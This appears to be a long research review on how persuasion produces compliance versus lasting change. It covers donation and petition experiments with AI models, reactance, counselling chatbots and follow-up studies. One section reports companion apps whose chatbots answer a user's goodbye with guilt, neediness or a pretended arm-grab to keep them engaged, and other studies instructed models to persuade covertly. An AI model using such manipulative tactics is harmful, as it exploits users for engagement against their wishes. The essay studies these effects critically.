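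Having given blood before did predict attendance. Among students who agreed, 82% of previous donors came to the donation centre, compared with 21% of those who had never given blood. In a second experiment, at a large urban university, callers reached 110 students with the blood request, and 27 agreed. Only four of the 135 students in the experiment gave blood.

Foss and Dempsey concluded that foot-in-the-door probably fails when the act requires a substantial sacrifice. In an earlier experiment near Toronto, the tactic had nearly doubled the number of people who gave to a cancer charity, but the average gift was less than a dollar.

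In the *Persuasion for Good* chats, many people who agreed to donate did not follow through, even though donating cost little and came within minutes. The person being persuaded agreed to donate in 236 of the 300 annotated chats. Wang and colleagues compared these promises with the amounts that people then entered in a private text box. Of the 236, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had said. (The paper reports the first group as 43%, but 88 out of 236 is 37%.) A reward for agreement would have given all 236 conversations the maximum score, though more than a third of them raised no money from the person who agreed.

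Seven people, however, gave more than they had mentioned in the chat. Wang and colleagues give no figure for people who declined and then donated anyway, but two students in Foss and Dempsey's first experiment gave blood without having agreed to. Scoring agreement can therefore miss successes as well as count failures as successes.

The task's design probably increased the number of empty promises. The researchers encouraged pairs to continue until they reached an agreement, so a worker who wanted to finish had a reason to say yes. The persuader could see the promise but not the amount the worker entered afterwards, and under Kelman's account, compliance should disappear once observation ends. Some workers may also have meant their promises but reconsidered when the money was about to come out of their pay.

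These data can't show which tactics produced the broken promises, because persuaders chose their own words and the annotators' label for foot-in-the-door covered remarks such as "sometimes even a small help is a lot", which need not involve two requests. The only strategy associated with more donations was giving practical information about how to donate, and Wang and colleagues point out that people who already intended to give may have asked for that information. Researchers have used the dataset to train persuasive agents, so it matters whether they measure success by promises or by actual donations.

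### Persuading people to sign real petitions

Hackenburg and colleagues ran much larger experiments in which AI models tried to persuade people using randomly assigned approaches. The two studies collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the UK. Each participant talked to a model about one of eight real petitions or, in the control group, a neutral topic such as recycling. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. The models had instructions to win a signature without revealing that they were trying to persuade. The average conversation took about seven minutes.

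The first study, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants and used five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. Participants also gave £0.08 more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and were 11.3 points more likely to leave money with that organisation when they could redirect it to another charity. They did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that raised funds for the organisation, though that result depended heavily on the child poverty petition.

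The second study, in March 2026, had 9,950 participants and used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Conversations with the AI raised signing by 19.7 points. This shows that AI conversations can produce actions as well as agreement, at least among paid participants.

This study also compared eight strategies. One gives the model facts and expert findings about the issue. Another, which the researchers call commitment escalation, is a modern version of the foot-in-the-door technique in which the model leads people from shared values to a stated intention and then to an explicit pledge. A third asks people to plan when, where and how they will act. Others appeal to emotion, anticipated regret, people's view of themselves as acting on their values, or evidence that individual actions make a difference. The last lets the model combine any of these.

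All eight strategies increased signing. The combined strategy raised it by 23.7 points, the planning strategy by 21.2 and commitment escalation by 20.6, which was close to the average for the other strategies. Giving facts about the issue had the smallest effect, at 16.2 points, although it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes to the petition. The experiment had no group in which a model simply asked for a signature, so it can't show how much commitment escalation added to a plain request.

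Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.18, which does not differ significantly from zero. In the first study, the correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type.

Neither figure rules out a substantial relationship, because the sample size is the number of conditions (15 in the first study and eight in the second), not the thousands of people who took part. By the standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first study and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The true correlation would have to be about 0.67 with 15 conditions, or 0.85 with eight, for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

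Noise makes the problem worse. Each strategy in the second study had about 1,000 participants, so chance could move its signing rate by up to three points in either direction. The best and worst strategies were only 7.5 points apart. When differences are this small relative to the error, the measured correlation tends to be closer to zero than the true one.

Better evidence for a gap comes from models that used more facts. In the first study, prompting a model to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other prompts. The effects on signing were about the same, at 12 and 13 points. Across conditions in both studies, attitudes changed more where participants said they had learned more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, but the corresponding correlations for signing were slightly negative. All of these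 correlations are based on the same small number of conditions, but the high ones for attitudes show that a strong relationship was detectable.

### Changing minds and moving supporters to act

Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their results using political scientists' distinction between persuasion, which changes a person's opinion, and mobilisation, which gets a person to act on an opinion they already hold. A campaign that needs votes can do either, but someone who already supports it may have little need for more arguments.

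The results fit this reading when broken down by participants' earlier opinions. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. The researchers checked whether this was a ceiling effect, since people who start near the top of a seven-point scale have little room to move up, and concluded that it did not explain the pattern. But the analysis was exploratory, and the distinction still needs a study designed to test it.

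A simple threshold could produce the same pattern. Suppose people sign only if their support is above 5 out of 7. A conversation that moves an opponent from 2 to 4 changes her attitude a great deal but doesn't get her to sign. A supporter already at 6 may need only a link and a reason to sign now. Attitudes would still affect whether people act, but comparing average effects could easily miss the connection.

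Whichever explanation is right, the strategy a developer selects would depend on what they score. Scoring attitudes would favour the model that supplied facts about the issue, but scoring signatures would put it last. A developer has to measure action directly to know whether a chatbot can get people to act, and can't infer from a count of signatures whether it changes minds.

### When the act is also compliance

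A signature is harder to obtain than a "yes", because participants had to enter their details on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organisation. But they signed minutes after the conversation, during a paid survey, and people can sign for the same reasons they make insincere promises. Someone may sign because she feels she owes the model a favour after a friendly chat, or because she has just described herself as someone who acts on her values and does not want to look inconsistent.

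The signature also stays on the petition if she changes her mind the next day. An immediate act like this is evidence of what she was willing to do in the minute it took to sign, whereas a later one, such as a second donation or continued support for the organisation, depends on what she wants by then.

Someone who already supports a petition may sign it sincerely right after a conversation with the model, even though the conversation didn't change her opinion. She would still agree with the petition a month later, and the model only prompted her to act. In the results, she would look the same as an opponent who signed to be polite. Comparing signatures with earlier attitudes helps separate the two, but it can't show whether someone whose attitude changed during the conversation still holds the new one.

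The petition experiments leave that unknown, because the researchers did not contact signers again. They did tell participants the study's purpose afterward, and it would be useful to know how many signers wished they had not signed once they learned that the model had been trying to persuade them.

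## Pressure, resistance and backfire

Pressure can get a person to agree and still turn them against the request or whoever made it. Suppose the charity's chatbot tells the woman that she must donate and that no decent person would refuse. She might donate just to end the conversation, or she might close the window and resolve never to give to that charity. Psychologists use the term reactance for the urge to resist when people feel their freedom to choose is threatened.

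### From threatened freedom to resistance

The American psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966. It applies when a person believes she is free to do something, such as keep her £10. If a message seems to take that choice away, she feels an unpleasant urge to get it back, and the urge is stronger the more the choice matters to her. Researchers now usually measure this state as a combination of anger and critical thoughts about the message. She can recover her sense of freedom by arguing back, dismissing the chatbot as a nuisance, or doing the opposite of what it asked.

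Experimenters usually create the threat through wording. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants, and the results broadly followed the theory. The forceful messages used phrases such as "must" and "have to", while the gentler ones used "could" and "consider" (Petrova, 2026, *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*). Adding more forceful features to a message did not reliably make people react more strongly.

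*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies and found that controlling language correlated with anger (0.21) and negative thoughts (0.17). Anger and negative thoughts in turn correlated negatively with persuasion (−0.23 and −0.18).

These correlations are modest, and together they imply an even weaker effect on persuasion. If controlling language reduced persuasion only by making people angry, its expected correlation with persuasion would be about −0.05 (0.21 × −0.23). Even that may overstate the effect, because someone who already disagrees with a message is likely to be both angrier and harder to persuade. Most of these experiments used a single written message, though, while a chatbot can send dozens in an evening. According to Petrova, Ma and colleagues suggested that small effects could add up over repeated exposure.

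These figures also give little support to the last step in the theory, in which people do the opposite of what a message urges. They compare forceful messages with gentle ones, so a forceful message could still move people in the intended direction, but less than a gentle one would. To show a reversal, researchers need a control group that received no message.

### Three meanings of backfire

People say persuasion has backfired when someone's belief moves away from the speaker's claim, when they do less of what the speaker asked for, or when their relationship with the speaker suffers. The woman might come to think worse of the charity, cancel a gift she already makes, or delete the app. Any of these can happen without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

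The best-known claim of backfire comes from *When Corrections Fail* (2010). The political scientists Nyhan and Reifler gave people a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some versions included a correction. Conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons, a result that became known as "the backfire effect".

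Larger experiments did not find a backfire effect. Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people, and none backfired. Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) tested evidence about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found no backfire either.

Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2015 that a correction reduced the false belief that the flu vaccine can cause flu, but also made people who worried about side effects less willing to get vaccinated. Haglin repeated the experiment in *The Limitations of the Backfire Effect* (2017) and found no such drop in willingness.

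Some apparent reversals are probably noise. If people answer the same question twice, a few will give a more extreme answer the second time by chance, especially if the question is vague. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer discussed this problem in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020). The same problem applies to chatbots, since a developer who counts the users whose answers moved the wrong way will find some.

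The failed replications show that corrections don't usually strengthen people's false beliefs, even on subjects where people have strong loyalties, though this may sometimes happen. Nyhan himself concluded in 2021 that the backfire effect could not explain why false political beliefs last. He argued that corrections often work at first, but that their effects fade or are outweighed by what politicians and the media keep repeating.

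### Mild and severe threats

An immediate measurement can miss a change in behaviour. Freedman (1965), in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance*, told children not to play with a very attractive toy. He threatened some severely and others mildly, then left each child alone with the toy. Several weeks later, he removed the threat and gave the children who had obeyed another chance to play with it. Those who had obeyed the mild threat were less likely to play with the toy than those who had obeyed the severe one.

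These two groups had behaved identically in the first session, so anyone scoring obedience that day would have rated the two threats equally successful with them.

Freedman drew his explanation from cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger had published in 1957. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when their actions and thoughts conflict, and they often relieve the discomfort by changing the thought. A severe threat gives a child a good reason to leave an attractive toy alone, but a mild warning doesn't give much of one. The child who obeys a mild warning can supply a reason by deciding that the toy wasn't so attractive, and that reason still applies after the threat has gone.

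The textbook chapter *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* describes a similar experiment in which children rated the toy before and after the threat. None of them played with it. Afterwards, the children who had heard the mild threat liked the toy less than they had at the start, and less than the children who had heard the harsh threat did. Reactance could explain why a harsh threat keeps a toy attractive, but not why a mild threat makes it less attractive.

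Freedman compared only children who had obeyed, so his result has another possible explanation. The mild threat may have failed to stop the keenest children, leaving a group that was less interested in the toy to begin with. The ratings experiment avoids this problem because no one in either group disobeyed.

Dissonance researchers tested the same idea on adults by asking them to write essays against their own opinions, a method known as induced compliance. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance* recounts how Brehm and others came to treat free choice as necessary for attitudes to change. Someone ordered to write the essay can use the order as a justification, but someone who chose to write it has to find another one. People with more choice should therefore change their attitudes more.

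Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this prediction with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. Two groups wrote an essay they disagreed with, one under high choice and the other under low choice. The third chose to write about a neutral topic. The disputed topic was an increase in tuition fees, according to the Association for Psychological Science article *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*.

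Students who wrote an essay they disagreed with changed their attitudes more than students who wrote a neutral one. But students who had a choice did not change their attitudes significantly more than students who followed instructions.

The result weakens the claim that free choice turns compliance into a real change of mind. It is less of a problem for the broader idea that acting against an opinion can change it, and Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science that the essay effect tends to support the theory's core. But the effect could have a cause other than dissonance, because students who write in favour of higher fees have to think of arguments for them and may persuade themselves in the process.

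The replication did not directly test Freedman's finding, which concerned children, a forbidden act and behaviour weeks later. But both depend on the prediction that lighter pressure produces more change, and that prediction now has less support. A developer therefore can't assume that a user who types "yes" will come to mean it just because nobody forced her. Asking her to write her own arguments for donating has somewhat better support, though the replication measured attitudes after an essay, not after a promise.

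### Confrontation in counselling

Counsellors who treat addiction have long disagreed about how hard to push. Confrontational counsellors challenge a client's excuses and tell him what his habit is doing to him. In motivational interviewing, which the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed, the counsellor instead asks open questions, reflects the answers back and lets the client voice his own reasons to change. The theory is that someone who is unsure about their drinking will defend it if the counsellor attacks it.

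*Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993) compared the two styles by randomly assigning 42 problem drinkers to a two-session check-up with a confrontational counsellor, the same check-up with a client-centred counsellor, or a waiting list. Drinking fell by 57% overall within six weeks and was still down a year later. Clients resisted the confrontational counsellors more, and those who resisted more had worse outcomes at one year. The more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client tended to drink a year later (r = 0.65).

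People often remember the trial for this correlation, but the two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking. Comparing the styles is the better test of cause and effect because clients were randomly assigned to them. The causation behind the correlation could run the other way, since a counsellor may confront a client more because the client is denying a serious problem. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.43 to 0.80 even if all 42 drinkers contributed to it. The researchers singled out this behaviour from several they had coded.

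Later studies measured what clients said in the session. Change talk is anything a client says in favour of changing, such as "I need to cut down", and sustain talk is anything in favour of carrying on. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 studies with 3,025 participants, most of whom were not seeking treatment. Nearly all the studies aimed to reduce a risky behaviour, usually drinking or drug use, and measured it again months later.

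| What the client said | Correlation with later risky behaviour |
|---|---|
| Amount of change talk | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Amount of sustain talk | 0.19 |
| Change talk as a share of both | −0.16 |

The number of statements clients made in favour of changing thus had almost no relationship to their later behaviour. The number they made against changing, known as sustain talk, was only slightly more informative. If sustain talk and later risky behaviour are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.19 means that about 56% of clients with above-average sustain talk would later have above-average risky behaviour, compared with 44% of the rest.

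A chatbot rewarded for the number of encouraging things its users say would therefore be optimising for something with no demonstrated link to their later behaviour. Penalising objections looks better on these figures, but a chatbot could learn to reduce objections by avoiding the subject of drinking, which would give nobody a reason to stop. Good counselling lets people talk about why they drink, and counsellors who used the recommended skills heard more sustain talk (r = 0.40) as well as more change talk (r = 0.55). Longer sessions contain more of everything, which inflates both correlations, but Magill and colleagues did not think that was the whole explanation.

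In the same meta-analysis, confronting, warning and giving unrequested advice went with more sustain talk, with a correlation of 0.16. If these behaviours did harm only by provoking sustain talk, their expected correlation with later behaviour would be about 0.03. They may do harm in other ways, but these data give little reason to expect an effect near the 0.65 found in the 1993 trial.

A simple count also treats weak and strong statements alike. The coding system in *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* rates the strength of each statement from −5 to +5, so "I want to cut back" can count differently from a vow never to use cannabis again. Amrhein and colleagues found in 2003 that statements of commitment late in a session predicted who had responded to treatment 12 months later. In a preliminary meta-analysis, *Do what you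 say and say what you are going to do*, Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019) also concluded that some kinds of change and sustain talk predict outcomes better than others. Agreement may therefore be worth more if it comes with a firm plan, but how much more is uncertain.

### What counselling chatbots are scored on

Several groups have built chatbots that use motivational interviewing. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) tested MIBot, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions that clinicians helped refine over many trial conversations. An automated system scored 98% of MIBot's statements as consistent with the method, compared with 92% in a set of high-quality human demonstrations. Change talk made up 59% of what smokers said for or against quitting, compared with 53% in the demonstrations.

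The 106 smokers also rated their confidence that they could quit, on a scale from 0 to 10, before the conversation, right after it and, unusually for this field, a week later.

| Average rating | Before | Right after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of succeeding | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Importance of quitting | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Readiness to quit now | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

About 1.7 of the 1.8 points gained in confidence remained, but this is not a retention ratio because the study had no control group. The researchers had also selected people mainly for low confidence. Some would have given an unusually low rating on the first day by chance, and their ratings would have risen without any chatbot. The change in readiness after a week was not statistically significant. The researchers chose confidence as their main measure because earlier research links it to success in quitting,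 but a smoker can feel more confident and go on smoking.

*Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2024) reports a closer equivalent of the 1993 trial. The researchers randomly assigned 229 smokers to a chatbot that used motivational interviewing or one that used confrontational counselling. Users rated the first chatbot better overall, mainly because they preferred talking to it. The researchers found no evidence that it motivated people to quit more than the second did. Intention to quit rose in both groups, and all the measurements were taken during or right after two short sessions held minutes apart.

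In this trial, as in the one with human counsellors, people reacted differently to the two styles, but there was no clear difference in the outcome that mattered. Selecting a chatbot on users' ratings would have favoured motivational interviewing. That may be a good choice, but the ratings did not show that it would lead more people to stop smoking.

Other developers have replaced the client with a language model. In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write out a counsellor's private reasoning, which a larger model then uses to compose a reply. The small model is rewarded for covering required topics, such as the client's beliefs and emotions, for matching reasoning that another model reconstructed from transcripts of good sessions, and for producing reasoning that a general reward model rates as sensible. None of these rewards depends on whether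 a client changes, and the team tested the system on simulated clients.

*Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Evoke-Sim, a simulated smoker for comparing counselling chatbots. Its profiles come from 83 real smokers' conversations with a chatbot. The simulated client starts out ambivalent, and the counsellor succeeds if the client eventually commits to a next step. The researchers point out that trials with people are slow and expensive, and that an untested counsellor could harm participants.

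Evoke-Sim can't provide independent evidence about confrontation, though. Its rules make the simulated client refuse or argue for smoking when a counsellor departs from motivational interviewing, so a confrontational counsellor will do badly. The simulation also counts a stated commitment as success, without testing whether the client keeps it.

### Companion apps and the long goodbye

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or support. Companies that sell them usually earn more when users stay longer, so they have a commercial incentive to keep users from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps respond when users say goodbye.

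The researchers collected 200 replies to a farewell from each of the six apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a standard goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". They checked whether the reply used guilt, neediness, pressure or another emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37%) used such a tactic. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none in 200 replies, so the share for all 1,200 was 31%.

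The rate of manipulative goodbyes varied from 59% on PolyBuzz to 14% on Chai. Such large differences suggest that these goodbyes are not inevitable in companion chatbots, but an audit can't show what causes such goodbyes. A company might have rewarded long conversations in training, or the model might be imitating possessive characters in fiction. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random, and some of those may have been possessive by design.

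De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read an exchange on an imaginary app containing either one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

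| The chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
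| Plea that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The largest reported increase in engagement was 14 times, although the averages for messages suggest nearly 16. The multiple is large partly because people who got an ordinary goodbye sent almost no further messages. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added between three and four messages and less than a minute and a half.

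In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of participants used the extra messages to repeat that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite. One told the needy chatbot, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Statistical analysis linked anger to more messages and more words, but not to more time. Reactance can therefore raise an engagement score, because an objection counts as another message.

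The hint about one more thing worked by making people curious instead. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't seem to depend on attachment to the chatbot.

The grab, the plea and the demand for an answer all increased people's stated intention to quit. The complaint about leaving too soon and the hint did not increase it significantly, even though people recognised both as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye. A company that rewarded its chatbot when users kept messaging after saying goodbye would therefore train it to use the hint, and would see no reason to change this if it surveyed users about quitting.

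This is evidence of backfire in the relationship, but it mostly concerns what people expect to do. Participants in the second experiment had never used the app, so they had nothing to give up by saying they would quit. A lonely person who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might resent the plea and still come back the next day. After the first experiment, a participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, and others, unprompted, described the chatbot as "clingy" and "possessive". To learn whether these pleas drive users away, a company could randomly vary its chatbot's response to goodbyes and record three months later who still uses the app and who has cancelled.

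## How long persuasion by AI conversation lasts

The longest follow-up of AI persuasion so far comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments comparing AI with expert human persuaders. Five to ten months after the conversations, most of the AI's effect had gone, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Other researchers have followed up after two weeks to four months, on subjects from conspiracy theories to the sale of kidneys, and some found that the effect had not faded.

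### AI against expert persuaders

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with either an AI model or a person, without knowing which. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by giving information. A typical conversation had six turns and took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

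To find people who could win, the researchers ran a tournament with 1,154 contestants and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues for the human side and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
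|---|---|---|
| 132 paid online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI and comparing their old messages with what it would have written. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their results improved too little to rule out chance.

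The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers limited a model to roughly the debaters' message length and pace. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the model did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 without them. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed opinions more.

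In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3p, which is 14.7p more.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. Of the 4,055 people in the three opinion experiments, 2,782 (69%) rated the same policies again.

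| | Right after | Five to ten months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Effect of human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

The AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%, but this difference doesn't establish that AI persuasion lasts longer. If both had kept 14%, the humans' later effect would have been 1.0 point and the AI's lead over them would have been 0.8 points. Both values fall inside the intervals.

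A reward based on opinion at the end of the conversation would have favoured the AI, which was still ahead months later. But the immediate scores overstated its lasting lead almost fourfold. Such scores may be less useful for choosing between two similar versions of a chatbot. If a one-point lead shrank in the same proportion, only about a quarter of a point would remain, and sampling error could easily hide or reverse it.

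Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as carelessness or a wish to please the researchers. A participant who raised her rating out of politeness in October would have little reason to remember that answer the following summer. So a small part of the AI's effect was probably lasting change in the sense used here. The rest could have been compliance or sincere changes of opinion that faded, and the follow-up can't distinguish between them.

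In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and decided again how much to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's lead had fallen from 14.7p to 1.4p, with an interval from −2.2p to 5.0p. If the effect on donations had faded at the same rate as the effect on opinions, about 2p of the lead would have remained, which is well within that interval. But the data make it unlikely that more than about a third of the lead remained.

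The first gifts could have been sincere despite the missing effect, since someone can be glad she gave 50p in the spring and see no reason to give again in the autumn. But a developer who trained a chatbot on first donations would have no evidence here that it was creating regular donors.

The researchers registered their plans for the main experiments in advance, but not for the follow-up, so they had more freedom in how to analyse it. Most people in the opinion experiments also took part several times, averaging about four conversations each, and may have been unusually willing to be argued with.

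### Dense messages that did not fade faster

Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that the AI's effect faded faster than the human debaters', although they drew that prediction from the elaboration likelihood model, which links lasting change to careful thought. Participants had time to think of objections while a debater spent a minute and a half typing. The AI's reply arrived at once and was five times as long, which left less opportunity to question each claim.

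The theory may be right and the comparison too imprecise to show it. The humans' remaining effect was so small that the true share retained could be anywhere from zero to about a quarter. Considered on its own, the AI's effect did fade as a superficial change should, since 86% of it disappeared.

Fewer objections also do not necessarily mean less thought. Someone who spends the pause thinking of objections is storing unfavourable thoughts, which would not help a new opinion last. Participants who talked to the full-speed AI also said they had learned more than those who talked to the slowed one. The full-speed AI gave them three times as many claims, so they may have been more likely to find one that mattered to them and that they remembered.

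The slowed model is a better comparison than the human persuaders because people and models differ in many ways besides speed. If people who talked to the slowed model had kept a larger share of their new opinions than people who talked to the fast one, that would support the original prediction.

### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

The best-known claim of durable AI persuasion concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to each person over three rounds with evidence against that theory, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20% on average, including among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. According to the article, as quoted by Nieman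 Lab, the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months".

*Science*, which had published the article, warned readers in 2026 that it contained errors. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and that a mistake in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public data. The researchers reported that a corrected analysis gave results of about the same size. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the findings in two independent experiments.

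Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026 that still show a reduction of about 20%, which remains at two months. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of the 2,190 first reported. Only the first of the two experiments, with 748 people after screening, had follow-ups at ten days and two months, so the evidence on duration comes from fewer people. That is still a respectable sample, and the errors are no particular reason to doubt the result.

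### Presidential candidates after a month

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked 2,306 Americans to talk to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump model moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale, and Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved about 2.3 points towards her. The researchers surveyed participants again more than a month later, and 84% answered.

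*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, reported that roughly a third of the effect persisted. The figure comes from a regression in which Lin and colleagues compared how far each participant's rating moved during the conversation with how far it was from its starting point a month later. On average, people whose rating had moved by 10 points were still 3.4 points from where they began, which gives an estimate of 34%, with an interval from 23% to 44%.

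Unlike the retention ratio, this quantity includes every change between the two ratings, whatever the cause. Some people may have changed their answer because they read the question more carefully the second time, and they might give the same answer again a month later. The regression counts that as lasting persuasion.

The researchers defend the method with simulations in which it recovers the true rate of persistence and detects persistence about twice as often as a direct comparison of the two groups. But in the simulated data the conversation causes every change between the first two ratings, so the simulations can't show how well the method works when some changes have another cause.

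Right after the conversation, people who had talked with the pro-Harris model and people who had talked with the pro-Trump model differed by about 3 points in candidate preference. A month later, 26% of that difference remained, and the remaining gap of roughly 0.8 of a point was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Results for vote choice show how far apart the two methods can be.

| Stated vote | Effect right after (percentage points) | Effect a month later | Share retained by direct comparison | Share retained by regression |
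|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Harris | 3.06 | 2.97 | 97% | 50% |
| For Trump | 2.22 | 0.04 | 2% | 63% |

By direct comparison, 97% of the effect on voting for Harris remained, but only 2% of the effect on voting for Trump did. In the regression, the two figures are closer together and the Trump effect lasts better. The initial effects were too small for either 97% or 2% to be a believable estimate of how well political persuasion lasts. Lin and colleagues chose the regression because it is less noisy, but it gains that precision by estimating something easier. The safest conclusion is that the immediate effect was small and that about a quarter of it may have lasted a month.

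### Moral judgements and humility after two weeks

Two studies found no loss of the persuasive effect after two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and four with one that kept to neutral subjects. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five.

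Among the 47 participants who returned, ratings in the leniency cases fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings of the neutral control cases also fell by 0.17 points between the second and third measurements. After subtracting the control, the effect was 0.47 points both times, a retention ratio of 100%, although Teng and colleagues describe it as growing over time.

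Only 26 people provided data for the stricter judgements. They moved further, from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though the second increase was not statistically significant.

Unusually high or low first ratings tend to move back towards the average by chance, as with the smokers who talked to MIBot, and here the chatbot always pushed them in that direction. The neutral cases included both high and low ratings, so these movements would largely cancel out in their average. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that they say rule out this explanation, but with 47 people the size of the lasting effect is still very uncertain.

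The same participants also rated how severely each person should be punished. The chatbot moved those ratings slightly at first, but the overall effect had disappeared two weeks later. A single conversation can thus have a lasting effect on one answer but not on a closely related one.

Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tried to teach people intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs might be wrong and need revising. A model explained the idea to participants, asked them to apply it to examples, and then had them come up with situations from their own lives where it would help. It questioned them at each stage. A control group had an unrelated conversation of the same length.

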